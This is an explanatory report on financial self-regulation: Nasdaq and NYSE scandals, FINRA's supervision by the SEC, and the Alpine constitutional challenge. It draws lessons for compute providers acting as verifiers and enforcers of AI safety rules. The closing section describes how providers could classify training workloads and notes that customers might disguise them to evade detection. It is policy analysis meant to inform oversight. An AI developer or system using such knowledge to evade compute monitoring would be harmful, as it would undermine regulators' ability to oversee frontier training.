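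This inaction had much to do with who ran the NASD. Its member firms held a majority of board seats, and committees made up mostly of people from the industry decided which disciplinary cases the staff could bring. Committees also judged those cases. The SEC found that dealers had used this influence to direct enforcement at firms they disliked. These firms used an automated system that forced dealers to honour their posted prices on small orders, which let some customers trade before slow dealers could update their quotes. The NASD listed a phone number for reporting violations of the system's rules and ran special inspections of its heaviest users.

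The NASD was much less energetic in pursuing dealers who refused to trade at their own posted prices, a serious breach in a market where customers depend on those prices. A victim had to file a written complaint and might wait months, and the dealer usually received a warning letter or a small fine. The NASD brought only six such cases against the larger firms from 1991 to 1994, then thirteen in 1995, after learning that the SEC was concerned. The increase came before the NASD reorganised, so outside scrutiny is a more likely cause than the new structure.

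### Penalties and new trading rules

In August 1996 the SEC censured the NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. The NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement. It also agreed to remove its industry committees' power to authorise cases and to have professional hearing officers preside over disciplinary hearings. The SEC accepted that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market.

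The Justice Department had already sued 24 dealers for price-fixing. Its investigators found no sign that all the dealers had ever met and explicitly agreed. The proposed settlement in *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996) required each firm to record and listen to at least 3.5% of its traders' working hours, up to 70 hours a week, and send suspicious conversations to the government. Officials could also arrive unannounced and listen to calls live, a level of monitoring that few self-regulators have ever applied to their own members.

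Investors also brought private lawsuits. According to CBS News' *$1B Nasdaq Settlement OK'd*, 37 brokerages agreed to pay $1.03 billion, then the largest civil antitrust settlement in history, while denying wrongdoing. PLANSPONSOR's *NASDAQ Settlement Checks Are In the Mail* (2000) put the number of claimants at about 1.25 million, or an average of roughly $820 each before legal fees. Most were paid more than six years after the study became public.

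New SEC rules also exposed dealers to more competition from January 1997. If a customer offered a better price than the dealer's own quote, the dealer generally had to show it to the market. Prices that dealers posted on networks such as Instinet counted towards Nasdaq's public best price. Eisenbeiss found that spreads in Microsoft and Cisco narrowed after the change. But Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) found that dealers quoting alone under their own names still used odd price steps only about 12% of the time, compared with 49% on the anonymous networks.

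### The New York specialists

The NYSE instead assigned each stock to a specialist, a trader on the exchange floor who ran the auction for that stock. When one customer wanted to buy and another wanted to sell, the specialist had to match them and stay out of the trade. When there was nobody to match, specialists could trade with their own firm's money to keep the market orderly. They saw incoming orders and could also trade for themselves, so customers depended on them to follow the rules.

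From 1999 to 2003, specialists at all seven firms then operating on the NYSE broke this duty in two main ways. If one customer wants to sell 1,000 shares and another wants to buy them, and the best quotes are $30.00 and $30.10, the specialist should match the two customers, perhaps at $30.05. In interpositioning, the specialist instead buys from the seller at $30.00 and sells to the buyer at $30.10, keeping $100. In trading ahead, the specialist fills one of the two orders from the firm's own account and leaves the other customer to trade at a worse price.

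In 2004 the seven firms settled with the SEC and the NYSE. They gave up more than $158 million, the estimated harm to customers, and paid $90 million in penalties. One of them, the specialist arm of Spear, Leeds & Kellogg, belonged to Goldman Sachs. Goldman Sachs and Spear, Leeds & Kellogg were also defendants in the Nasdaq antitrust case.

The SEC then took action against the exchange itself. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (2005) describes a surveillance system that could hardly have caught most of the misconduct:

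- The computer flagged a trade only if the customer's order had been visible for at least 90 seconds, later cut to 60.
- It also ignored trades when the gap between the quoted prices was under 6.25 cents. That threshold stayed in place for almost a year and a half after the NYSE began quoting prices in single cents.
- Until June 2002, analysts generally checked one randomly chosen day a month for each firm, and no more than three alerts from that day.

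Even this system produced nearly 4,000 alerts from 1999 to 2002. Staff thought that about three-quarters of those they reviewed were probably real violations, but they referred only about 200 for further investigation. Investigators then accepted firms' explanations with little checking. In 2001 one firm blamed most of 28 violations on "inadvertent clerical error". Trading ahead took several more keystrokes than the two needed to match customers' orders, so it was unlikely to happen repeatedly by mistake.

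During those four years the NYSE issued six warning letters and 24 fines for this conduct. The fines totaled about $17,500, while the harm to customers was roughly 9,000 times as large. Investigators referred no cases to the exchange's enforcement division. They often dismissed small violations because they assumed nobody would cheat for so little, but thousands of small gains added up to a large sum.

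In 1999 the SEC had already found that the NYSE failed to stop illegal trading by another group of members, independent floor brokers, and had ordered it to improve its supervision of everyone on the floor, including specialists. The exchange made some changes, but the specialists' misconduct continued for several more years. A government agency can order a self-regulator to improve its supervision and then take years to notice that the supervision is still inadequate.

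Individual guilt was harder to prove. Investment Executive's *Former NYSE specialist members charged with securities fraud* reported that the SEC brought allegations against 20 people in April 2005 and that prosecutors charged 15. In 2009 an SEC administrative decision found that several former specialists had broken NYSE rules but cleared them of fraud.

### Richard Grasso's pay

During the specialist investigation, a dispute arose over the pay of the NYSE's chairman and chief executive, Richard Grasso. In August 2003 the exchange disclosed that it was paying him $139.5 million in accumulated savings, bonuses and retirement benefits. The NYSE was still a non-profit, and its net income for that year was $49.6 million. It then emerged that Grasso was due another $48 million, which he agreed to give up. He resigned on 17 September at the board's request.

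The way the board set Grasso's pay mattered more for regulation than the amount, though the amount attracted most of the attention. Several of the directors who approved the pay ran firms that the NYSE regulated, and Grasso was in charge of the staff who policed those firms. He also had considerable influence over who sat on the pay committee. This created a conflict of interest even if nobody made an improper bargain. Grasso's defenders replied that experienced directors had approved every payment and that he had run the exchange well. There is no good evidence that his pay caused the weak surveillance of specialists.

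New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued Grasso in 2004 under a state law that limits pay at non-profits. A judge ordered him to return much of the money, but appeals courts reversed this in 2008, and Grasso kept it. By then the NYSE had become a for-profit company, and one of the courts held that the attorney general no longer had authority to pursue the case.

### Who discovered the failures

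People inside Nasdaq's self-regulator knew about the convention first. A magazine published part of the story, and two professors then produced evidence that officials could not easily ignore. Government investigators established how dealers enforced the convention because they could demand recordings and make traders testify. The NYSE, a competitor, also helped when its letter to a Nasdaq company prompted the 1990 committee discussion.

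The NYSE deserves more credit for uncovering the specialists' misconduct. In June 2002, after finding significant interpositioning by one specialist, it began a study of the whole trading floor. The results that December showed the practice was widespread, and the exchange opened a broader investigation. But it could have found the problem sooner. Its internal auditors had been recommending better surveillance since 1996, six years before the study.

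Outsiders also had less chance of finding the problem in New York. Nasdaq's quotes were available to researchers, and Christie said in *Even Eighths Seemed Odd*, from Vanderbilt's Owen School, that he still marvelled that nobody had systematically examined them earlier. Specialists' misconduct showed up in detailed order records that the exchange held. A compute provider's evidence about its customers would be more like those order records, because usage logs, security reports and safety test results are mostly private. Academics and journalists could not check whether a provider was enforcing its conditions unless it published data or gave someone access.

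### Separating the regulator from the business

The first remedy was to put regulation and business in different organisations. In 1994 the NASD asked a committee led by the former senator Warren Rudman to review its structure. On the committee's advice, it created two subsidiaries in 1996, one to regulate brokers and one to run Nasdaq. Half the directors of each came from outside the industry, as did a majority of the parent's board. The NASD still owned both subsidiaries, but it began selling Nasdaq in 2000 and completed the separation in 2006.

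After Grasso left, the NYSE barred people from member firms and listed companies from serving as directors, and created a chief regulatory officer who reported to the board instead of the chief executive. Richard Ketchum, who had called the Nasdaq study slanderous ten years earlier, was the first to hold the post. A committee of directors took control of the regulators' budget, pay and staffing. In its 2005 settlement, the exchange set aside $20 million for outside audits of its regulation every two years until 2011, and the SEC decided not to fine it.

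In 2006 the NYSE merged with Archipelago, an electronic exchange, and became a for-profit, publicly traded company. It moved its regulatory staff into a non-profit subsidiary. The following year the NYSE and the NASD combined their regulation of brokers to form FINRA.

A change of ownership replaces one conflict of interest with another. An exchange owned by brokers may go easy on them. One owned by outside shareholders has less reason to protect any particular broker, but it may want to spend less on surveillance or avoid upsetting customers who bring in a lot of trading. It may also want to list its shares on its own market, where it would have to supervise itself. When Australia's exchange did this in 1998, the government's securities regulator took over supervision of that one listing.

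Separating regulation from the trading business made it harder for dealers to block a case against another dealer, and it protected regulators' budgets from the people running that business. Its effect on the original abuses is less clear. Publicity, lawsuits and new trading rules narrowed Nasdaq's spreads, and electronic trading later removed much of the specialists' role. In 2008 the NYSE replaced specialists with dealers who did not get an early look at incoming orders.

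The new structure also did not ensure that exchanges obeyed their own rules. Courthouse News reported in *New York Stock Exchange Pays SEC $4.5 Million* on a 2014 settlement over business practices that either broke the NYSE exchanges' rules or required a rule the exchanges did not have. Separate regulators still depend on the business they oversee for data and usually for money.

A hyperscaler that also develops frontier AI could copy part of this arrangement by putting the people who check safety conditions in a separate unit, with a protected budget and a head who reports to independent directors. That might stop a sales manager from waiving a condition for a large customer. But the directors would still owe their duties to the company's shareholders, who profit from both the compute rentals and the models.

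### London moves listing to a public regulator

Britain went further with listing rules. The London Stock Exchange had long decided which companies could join the official list. In 1999 it announced a plan to convert from a members' organisation into a shareholder-owned company, and that October the government said it would transfer the listing authority to the Financial Services Authority (FSA), a public regulator. The exchange's members approved the new ownership in March 2000, and the FSA took over as listing authority on 1 May.

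The FSA took over the listing rules, the review of companies' prospectuses and the power to suspend or cancel a listing. The exchange kept a narrower set of rules about which securities could trade on its market, so a company joining the main market needed approval from both. The exchange also kept full control of AIM, its market for smaller companies. It writes AIM's rules and relies on approved advisers to vet applicants.

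After the transfer, the people who decided on official listings no longer worked for a company that earned fees from them. But the transfer did not protect listing standards from international competition. In 2018 the FSA's successor, the Financial Conduct Authority, created a special category for companies controlled by foreign states, shortly after Saudi Arabia's national oil company considered listing in London. In 2024, after years of worry that companies were choosing New York, it stopped requiring shareholder votes on most large acquisitions and relaxed its limits on shares with unequal voting rights. Some large investors objected that the 2024 changes weakened their protection. A public body that set safety conditions for compute would not depend on rent from developers, but its government might still fear losing data centres and AI companies to countries with looser rules.

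## FINRA and the SEC: how a self-regulator is supervised and what it achieves

Britain moved its listing authority to a public regulator, but the United States left the day-to-day regulation of brokers to a private one, FINRA. It oversees about 3,200 firms and the 630,000 people registered to work for them. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and can bar brokers from the industry. The SEC approves its rules and can overturn its penalties.

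### Compulsory membership

The Maloney Act of 1938 first allowed brokers to form regulatory associations. NASD membership was voluntary, but members could deny non-members the discounts that dealers gave one another, so few firms could afford to stay out. From the 1960s the SEC regulated the remaining non-members directly. Congress ended that arrangement in 1983, and since then nearly every broker that deals with the public has had to belong to a registered securities association, of which FINRA is the only general one.

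Compulsory membership removes the problem that General Motors exposed at the NYSE. A broker that dislikes a FINRA rule cannot move to a more lenient competitor, and a firm that FINRA expels can no longer do business with the public. But members also cannot punish a badly run FINRA by leaving, so the SEC has to provide the discipline that competition otherwise would.

### The SEC's powers over FINRA

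Section 19 of the Securities Exchange Act sets out most of these powers, under the title *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* in the U.S. Code.

| Subsection | Power or duty | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19(b) | FINRA must file every rule change, and the SEC approves or rejects it after public comment | Fee changes and interpretations of existing rules can take effect on filing |
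| 19(c) | The SEC can add to, delete or rewrite FINRA's rules | The change must serve the purposes of the Act |
| 19(d) and (e) | The SEC can review a sanction and uphold, reduce or cancel it, or send the case back | The SEC cannot increase the sanction |
| 19(g) | FINRA must obey its own rules and enforce them against its members | FINRA can plead a "reasonable justification or excuse" |
| 19(h) | The SEC can censure FINRA, restrict its activities, suspend it for up to a year or revoke its registration | The SEC must first give notice and an opportunity for a hearing |

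The SEC normally has 45 days after publishing a proposed rule to approve it, reject it or open proceedings, and it can extend this to 90. If it opens proceedings, it has at most 240 days from publication to decide. If the SEC misses a deadline, the rule counts as approved. The SEC must also approve any rule that is consistent with the Act, even if its own staff could have written a better one. If it wants a different rule, it can use its power to amend a self-regulator's rules, which the D.C. Circuit interpreted narrowly in the dispute over shareholder votes.

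SEC reviews of FINRA sanctions mostly protect brokers from harsh treatment. A broker has 30 days to apply for a review, in which the SEC checks whether the broker did what FINRA alleged, whether this broke a rule and whether FINRA applied the rule properly. The SEC can also reduce a penalty that is excessive or that restricts competition unnecessarily. The procedure helps customers much less when FINRA is too lenient, because if FINRA never brings a case, there is no decision to appeal.

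Sections 19(g) and 19(h) cover leniency instead. The SEC relied on the duty to enforce when it censured the NASD in 1996 and acted against the NYSE in 2005. It can also remove an SRO's officers and directors who, without good reason, fail to enforce the rules. Revoking FINRA's registration is much less plausible. Brokers would have no general association left to join, although the law requires them to belong to one, and the SEC would have to oversee 3,200 firms itself.

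The SEC also depends on FINRA for much of its evidence. In 2011 the SEC found that the head of FINRA's Kansas City office had arranged for staff to alter records hours before giving them to SEC inspectors. It was the third time in eight years that employees of FINRA or the NASD had given the SEC altered or misleading documents. The SEC ordered FINRA to hire a consultant and improve its training, which was a mild response to interference with an inspection.

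### One case from examination to appeal

InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) describes a case that went through most of this system. Eric Smith founded Consulting Services Support Corporation in 1998, owned most of it and ran it. One of its subsidiaries was a FINRA member broker. Smith never registered with FINRA, believing it had no authority over him if he stayed out of the daily securities business.

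He became much more involved between 2010 and 2015, when he managed three debt offerings and directed the broker's representatives to sell bonds using documents he had prepared. Four investors put $130,000 into the last offering, whose documents contained false or misleading statements about the company's finances and prospects.

A routine FINRA examination and investor complaints revealed this, and FINRA charged Smith with fraud and other violations. In a contested case, a hearing officer employed by FINRA chairs a panel with two current or former members of the securities industry, according to FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions*. The losing side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, whose members come from inside and outside the industry. FINRA ordered Smith to repay the $130,000 and barred him from working with any member firm.

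The SEC upheld the decision. Smith then appealed to the Sixth Circuit, a federal court, which ruled against him in June 2026. He no longer disputed the findings but argued that a private body could not discipline someone who had never joined it. The judges replied that the law covers anyone associated with a member, which included Smith because he controlled one.

More than ten years passed between the misconduct and the court's ruling. A sanction can take effect much sooner, because asking the SEC for a review does not suspend it unless the SEC orders a stay. A barred broker can therefore be out of work for years before winning an appeal.

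Smith also claimed a right to a jury. The Supreme Court had held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that if the SEC wants to fine someone for securities fraud, it must sue in court, where the defendant can have a jury. The Sixth Circuit did not decide whether this applied to FINRA, because Smith had not raised the point with the SEC. But the majority said he "may well have been entitled" to a jury, which gave other brokers a reason to keep making the argument.

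### FINRA's money, sanctions and board

Most of FINRA's money comes from the firms it regulates. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) shows that regulatory fees on firms' trading, revenue, staff and branches made up 60% of FINRA's operating revenue. Another 23% came from charges for services such as registrations and examinations, and 17% came from contract work, mainly for exchanges and a shared database of trades.

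| FINRA in 2025 | |
| --- | --- |
| Operating revenue, after rebates to members | $1,663.0 million |
| Expenses | $1,715.6 million |
| Employees at year end | about 3,700, down from about 4,200 |
| Routine examinations of firms | 970 |
| Examinations or investigations prompted by a specific concern | more than 6,500 |
| Cases referred to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement | 1,729 |
| Fines | $77.6 million |
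| Restitution ordered for investors | $17.1 million |
| People suspended and barred | 235 and 187 |
| Firms suspended and expelled | 4 and 1 |

FINRA (2026) assumes no income from fines when it plans a year's spending, and its board can use the money only for listed purposes such as education and new technology. This removes the incentive to impose fines to balance the budget, though FINRA's fees still come from its members. In 2025 the board approved $150 million in rebates to member firms, nearly twice what FINRA collected in fines. Heavy trading had raised fee income that year, and a non-profit can reasonably return a surplus. FINRA could instead have spent the money on more investigators, but it cut its staff by about an eighth through buyouts and other measures.

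The number of cases is falling as well. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, 22% fewer than the year before, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). Total fines rose, so the average fine per case did too. FINRA barred 187 people, about three in every 10,000 registered brokers. These counts don't show whether the industry is honest or the regulator is lenient, because either would produce few sanctions.

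FINRA's by-laws require more public members than industry members on its board. Firms elect seven of the ten industry members: three for small firms, one for mid-sized firms and three for large ones. The public majority comes from reforms the SEC demanded thirty years ago, after the Nasdaq scandal. *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), from the small news site Bureaucracy Times, reported in November that FINRA had asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold the majority instead.

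Some critics think FINRA already combines the weaknesses of public and private regulators. Hester Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, argued in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* that it does not answer to the industry as a true self-regulator would, yet holds broad government powers without the safeguards that bind a public agency. An industry majority on the board would address the complaint about accountability to the industry but aggravate the one about missing safeguards.

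### Why a self-regulator prefers weak enforcement

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models an SRO that polices fraud. The SRO decides how often to investigate its members and how heavily to punish fraud. The members then compete for customers by offering contracts. Because the SRO wants its members to prosper, it investigates less often than customers would choose.

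Weak enforcement helps members who plan to cheat, but in the model honest members also profit from it, because it stops competition from driving down their fees. A simplified version of the model shows how this works.

Suppose a broker invests a customer's money, and half the time the investment earns an extra $100. Only the broker sees the result, so after a good one the broker could report a bad one and keep the $100. The SRO investigates a fraction *p* of bad reports, and a broker caught lying loses everything from the trade. Lying is therefore worth (1 − *p*) × $100 on average. To make honesty pay at least as well, the customer has to offer the broker a fee *f* after a good result, where

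*f* ≥ (1 − *p*) × $100.

A $20 fee is enough to keep a broker honest if the SRO investigates 80% of bad reports, but the fee has to be $60 if it investigates only 40%. A competitor can't then win customers by offering to work for $30, because customers know that a broker earning $30 would do better by lying. The SRO can therefore raise the minimum fee by investigating less, but only up to a point, because customers who keep too little of the gain will stop using brokers.

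Now suppose a government agency can also investigate brokers. Its investigations cost more than the SRO's, so it steps in only when the SRO does so little that extra investigations are worth the expense. Say the agency steps in when the SRO investigates fewer than 70% of bad reports. The SRO will then investigate 70%, and the fee falls to $30. Members would prefer 40%, but the agency would then step in and push their fees down further.

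In their full model, DeMarzo and colleagues also found that the SRO does just enough to keep the government from acting, so an agency that rarely brings a case may still be protecting customers. That protection depends on a believable threat of government action. If the agency loses staff or expertise, its investigations become more expensive, and the SRO can relax its own enforcement without provoking it.

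*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* reports an experiment that supported these predictions. Government oversight largely offset the members' market power, even when it was less efficient than the SRO's own oversight. The researchers chose the conditions to match the theory, so the results are better evidence for the model's logic than for how FINRA will behave. The NASD's history is also consistent with the predictions, since it pursued more of the dealers who refused to honour their quotes once it knew that the SEC was concerned.

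In the model, the government can see how strictly the SRO enforces its rules. In practice, the SEC took years to discover how little the NYSE was doing to police its specialists. Compute providers that enforced their own safety conditions would have the same incentive to enforce them weakly, unless an agency could observe their enforcement and credibly threaten to take it over.

### Repeat offenders and erased records

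FINRA runs BrokerCheck, a free public database of brokers' careers, customer disputes and disciplinary records. Economists have used it to study what happens to brokers after misconduct.

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) tracks all financial advisers registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15% did. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of these found another job in the industry within a year, often at firms where misconduct was already more common.

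These results suggest that FINRA lets many risky people keep working. They do not prove that a government agency would do better, because the study had no comparable group of brokers regulated directly by the SEC. Recorded misconduct also depends on detection, so a stricter regulator might record more of it for a while. The study also counted settlements with customers, some of which firms pay to avoid the cost of a dispute. But if the records were mostly noise, brokers with such settlements would not be so much more likely to offend again.

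A public record protects customers only if it is complete. Brokers can ask arbitrators in FINRA's dispute system to recommend expungement, which permanently removes an allegation from the record once a court confirms the recommendation. A customer who has already settled has little reason to object, so arbitrators have often heard only the broker's side.

In *Deleting Misconduct*, Honigsberg and Jacob (2021) studied more than 6,000 expungement requests. Arbitrators granted most of them, although FINRA had described expungement as an extraordinary remedy. Brokers who succeeded in erasing an allegation were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. Some of the erased allegations were probably false, but as a group they contained information that future customers could have used.

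FINRA tightened the process in October 2023. Many requests now require unanimous agreement from three specially trained arbitrators, and state regulators are notified and can take part. FINRA had known for years that critics considered the old procedure too easy. The reform at least shows that outside research can push a self-regulator to change when the self-regulator publishes enough data for researchers to use.

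### Madoff and Stanford

Two large Ponzi schemes, frauds that pay earlier investors with money from later ones, came to light soon after FINRA was formed. In December 2008 Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, confessed to a fraud that he estimated at $50 billion, including fictitious profits shown on customers' statements. Two months later the SEC sued Allen Stanford, who had sold about $7 billion of certificates of deposit issued by his bank in Antigua. *Self-Regulation of the Retail Securities Markets* (Irwin, 2012) discusses the failure of both the SEC and FINRA to uncover the Madoff scheme.

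A committee of FINRA's board reviewed FINRA's own part in the two cases and reported in 2009. Its findings on Stanford were the more damaging. Between 2003 and 2005, the NASD had received credible warnings from at least five sources that the CDs might be fraudulent. Staff did not investigate fully, partly because they doubted that CDs from a foreign bank were securities and therefore within their authority. In 2007 FINRA fined Stanford's American brokerage $10,000 over misleading sales material for the CDs but did not discover that the CDs themselves were fraudulent.

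FINRA had regularly examined Madoff's brokerage, but the fraud was in his investment advisory business, and FINRA has no authority over advisers. The committee accepted this limit, though it said examiners had come across facts that, with hindsight, deserved further questions. The limit is also a less convincing explanation for missing the fraud because Madoff's advisory clients held their accounts at the brokerage that FINRA examined.

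The SEC did no better, despite having authority over both businesses. Its inspector general found that it had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had conducted three examinations and two investigations without finding the fraud. SEC examiners in Fort Worth suspected as early as 1997 that Stanford was running a Ponzi scheme. They reached similar conclusions in three later examinations, but their colleagues in enforcement took no effective action for years.

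These failures weaken any simple argument for replacing FINRA with a government agency. Conflicts of interest may have contributed to the private regulator's passivity, but the SEC had no member firms to please and still missed both frauds. Staff at both organisations lacked some of the necessary skills, worried about the limits of their authority and failed to connect warnings held in different offices. Having two regulators may have made these problems worse, since each could assume that a doubtful case was the other's responsibility.

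### The defence of an industry-funded regulator

The best argument for FINRA is that it has the resources to do a lot of routine work. Its expenses in 2025 were not far below the SEC's budget of about $2.1 billion, even though the SEC also oversees listed companies, investment funds and exchanges. In 2025 FINRA analysed an average of 884.9 billion market events a day, looking for manipulation across 35 stock and options exchanges, which is more of the market than any single broker or exchange could see.

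Investment advisers are a rough comparison because they have no SRO. In 2012, members of Congress who wanted to create one cited figures showing that the SEC had examined about 8% of advisers the year before. The SEC and FINRA together had examined 58% of brokers. Many advisers opposed the plan, partly because of the likely cost of membership, and Congress did not pass it. The SEC later increased its adviser examinations, in part by moving staff away from brokers and relying more on FINRA.

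That was an efficient use of SEC staff, but the model of DeMarzo and colleagues implies that each time the SEC gives up its own capacity to examine brokers, it makes FINRA harder to replace and its own threat to step in less believable.

FINRA says it costs taxpayers nothing. The SEC also collects industry fees that offset its budget, and investors probably bear some of the cost of both regulators through higher charges. The more important difference is that Congress sets the SEC's spending each year, while FINRA can raise its own fees, subject to SEC oversight, and pay what it needs to recruit people who understand trading.

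Member firms also contribute expertise. They comment on draft rules, serve on committees and sit on disciplinary panels, which can keep FINRA from writing unworkable rules. The Nasdaq scandal showed how members can misuse such positions. The number of examinations is also a poor measure of their quality, since examiners had visited both Madoff's and Stanford's firms before the frauds there were exposed.

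### *Alpine* and government power in private hands

The law that makes FINRA effective also leaves it open to constitutional challenge. A private club can normally expel a member without anyone's permission, but expulsion is much closer to an act of government when the government bars people from an occupation unless they belong to the club. The private nondelegation doctrine allows a private body to help administer federal law only if a public agency keeps authority over it.

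Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, used this doctrine against FINRA. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* traces the dispute to a complaint that FINRA filed in 2019. In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' funds, traded without permission and charged unfair prices. The panel expelled the firm and ordered it to stop these practices and pay more than $2.3 million in restitution. Alpine appealed within FINRA and sued in federal court that October.

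In April 2023, while that appeal was undecided, FINRA accused Alpine of more than 35,000 violations of the order to stop and of charging customers over $4 million in unreasonable fees. It began an expedited proceeding that could have expelled the firm. Under the normal rules, expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it, so Alpine might have been out of business by the time the SEC ruled.

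In November 2024, the D.C. Circuit ruled only on whether Alpine should get temporary protection, which depended on how likely it was to win and to suffer irreparable harm. According to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024), the majority held that FINRA probably could not expel a member from the industry without prior SEC review. The court let the expedited proceeding continue but barred FINRA from carrying out an expulsion until the SEC had reviewed it. Judge Walker would have stopped the proceeding because he thought FINRA was exercising executive power that the Constitution reserves for officials answerable to the president.

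The ruling has had a limited effect on FINRA's daily work. FINRA rewrote its rules so that expedited expulsions and similar sanctions wait until the SEC has completed its review or the firm has waived it (FindKnowDo, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to FINRA Powers*). In March 2025, FINRA's appeal council upheld Alpine's expulsion in the original case but put the expulsion on hold pending SEC review (InvestmentNews, *Finra moves to boot Alpine Securities*, 2025). The council also cut the restitution to $802,678.77 (AltsWire, *Alpine Securities Expelled by FINRA Amid Federal Court Fight Over Regulator's Constitutionality*). Alpine wanted a broader ruling, but the Supreme Court declined to hear *Alpine Securities Corporation, Petitioner v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, et al* (2025) that June.

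In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington dismissed Alpine's lawsuit. She held that FINRA is a private entity, so the Constitution's rules on appointing government officers do not apply to it. She also found no unlawful delegation, because FINRA is subordinate to the SEC and many of its actions need the SEC's approval to take legal effect. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reported that the claim to a jury trial had to go directly to an appeals court. Alpine planned to appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

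Under Howell's reasoning, FINRA is private enough to avoid some constitutional limits on government, yet it holds power over a whole industry through the SEC. Lawyers for other brokers are still challenging this arrangement. *FINRA Under Fire* (2026), from the law firm Shumaker, describes a lawsuit in which Boustead Securities argues that a public complaint from FINRA can cut a firm off from the market before the SEC has any chance to act. SEC review before expulsion would not prevent that harm.

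Congress can strengthen an agency's control over a private regulator when a court finds it too weak, as it did in horse racing. In 2020 Congress gave a private authority power to write national safety and anti-doping rules for the sport. The Federal Trade Commission had to approve rules that were consistent with the statute but could not freely change them, and in 2022 the Fifth Circuit held this arrangement unconstitutional. Congress responded within weeks by letting the commission add to and modify the rules, much as the SEC can under section 19(c). Further lawsuits over the authority's enforcement powers followed.

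Courts have allowed private regulators more authority when an agency can rewrite their rules and reconsider their penalties, but review takes time. Under its amended rules, FINRA must wait for SEC review before expelling a firm, even if it believes the firm is still overcharging customers. A body with legal power to make every compute provider cut off an unsafe developer would probably face a similar requirement. It could act quickly only if the supervising agency had enough expert staff to review the evidence in days, or could itself order a temporary stop.

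## The 2024 proposal to make cloud firms verifiers and enforcers of AI rules

An agency reviewing a decision to cut off a developer would need evidence of how the developer had used its chips, and compute providers hold much of that evidence. *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how governments could use it. They argue that providers should be legally required to help enforce government rules for developers.

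Heim and colleagues intend this delegated enforcement to complement the regulation of developers. They briefly suggest that providers could also enforce safety requirements in their own terms of service, but most of the paper is about public rules.

Heim and colleagues' main example of a public rule was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Developers had to report any training run that used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps used to measure training compute. They also had to report their security measures and safety test results, and the order called for cloud firms to identify their foreign customers. The order included no way to check developers' reports, and Heim and colleagues thought cloud providers could do this. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act still uses a compute threshold.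 It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the model's developer.

### Four roles for a compute provider

| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility in 2024, according to Heim and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Securer | Protects the buildings, hardware and networks that hold AI models | Good enough against opportunistic thieves, but not against expert hackers with a government behind them |
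| Record keeper | Stores data on who used which chips and for how long | Highly feasible, because providers already collect most of it |
| Verifier | Checks who customers are and whether they use compute as they claim | Likely feasible for identity, type of work and amount of compute, but not for details of code or data |
| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off access to compute | Highly feasible for a whole account, but not for one particular model |

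Security is partly the customer's job. A provider guards the building, updates the hardware and defends the network, but a developer whose employees leak their passwords can still have its models stolen.

Record keeping takes little judgement, since the provider mostly stores data it already needs for billing. After an accident, investigators could use these records to find out which company trained the model involved. Verification is more demanding. If a developer says it trained several small models instead of one large one, the provider has to compare that claim with the activity it recorded.

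Cloud providers have more penalties to choose from than the NYSE has for listed companies. Before closing a customer's account, a provider can stop one suspicious workload while it investigates, reduce the customer's capacity or charge a fine.

Heim and colleagues want to keep verification separate from enforcement. A provider might cut off a customer after a police warning without having detected anything itself, or it might report a violation and let a regulator choose the penalty. They found that US law gave the government no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might do harm later. They also found that the existing powers over foreign customers did not cover domestic developers. A new law would have to say when a developer may use large amounts of compute, how regulators pass their decisions to providers, who is responsible for what, and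 how decisions can be appealed.

### Telling training from other work

Providers generally promise not to look at customers' code or data, except to keep their systems running or when the law compels them. They can still learn a lot from billing records and from monitoring data on power use, network traffic and how busy the chips are. Commercial providers told Heim and colleagues in interviews that they often already collected such monitoring data to improve their services.

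In 2024 a frontier training run typically kept tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate. The chips exchanged data with each other in regular patterns and sent little to the internet. Inference, the running of a trained model, produces a different pattern of activity when the model serves the public, because requests arrive from outside and their number rises and falls during the day.

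Heim and colleagues describe how a provider could turn these differences into a routine check:

1. List the clusters it rents out that are large enough to train a frontier model efficiently.
2. Record how known workloads behave on those clusters, and use the recordings to set thresholds or to train a classifier, a program that sorts workloads into types.
3. Verify the identity of any customer that wants such a cluster, and ask what the customer plans to do with it.
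4. Compare the answer with the classifier's result, and investigate if the two disagree or the classifier is unsure.

Early classifiers recognised AI workloads with 95% accuracy, but researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, on only a few types of hardware. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate could be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Customers might also disguise their workloads, and Ansari found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against this.

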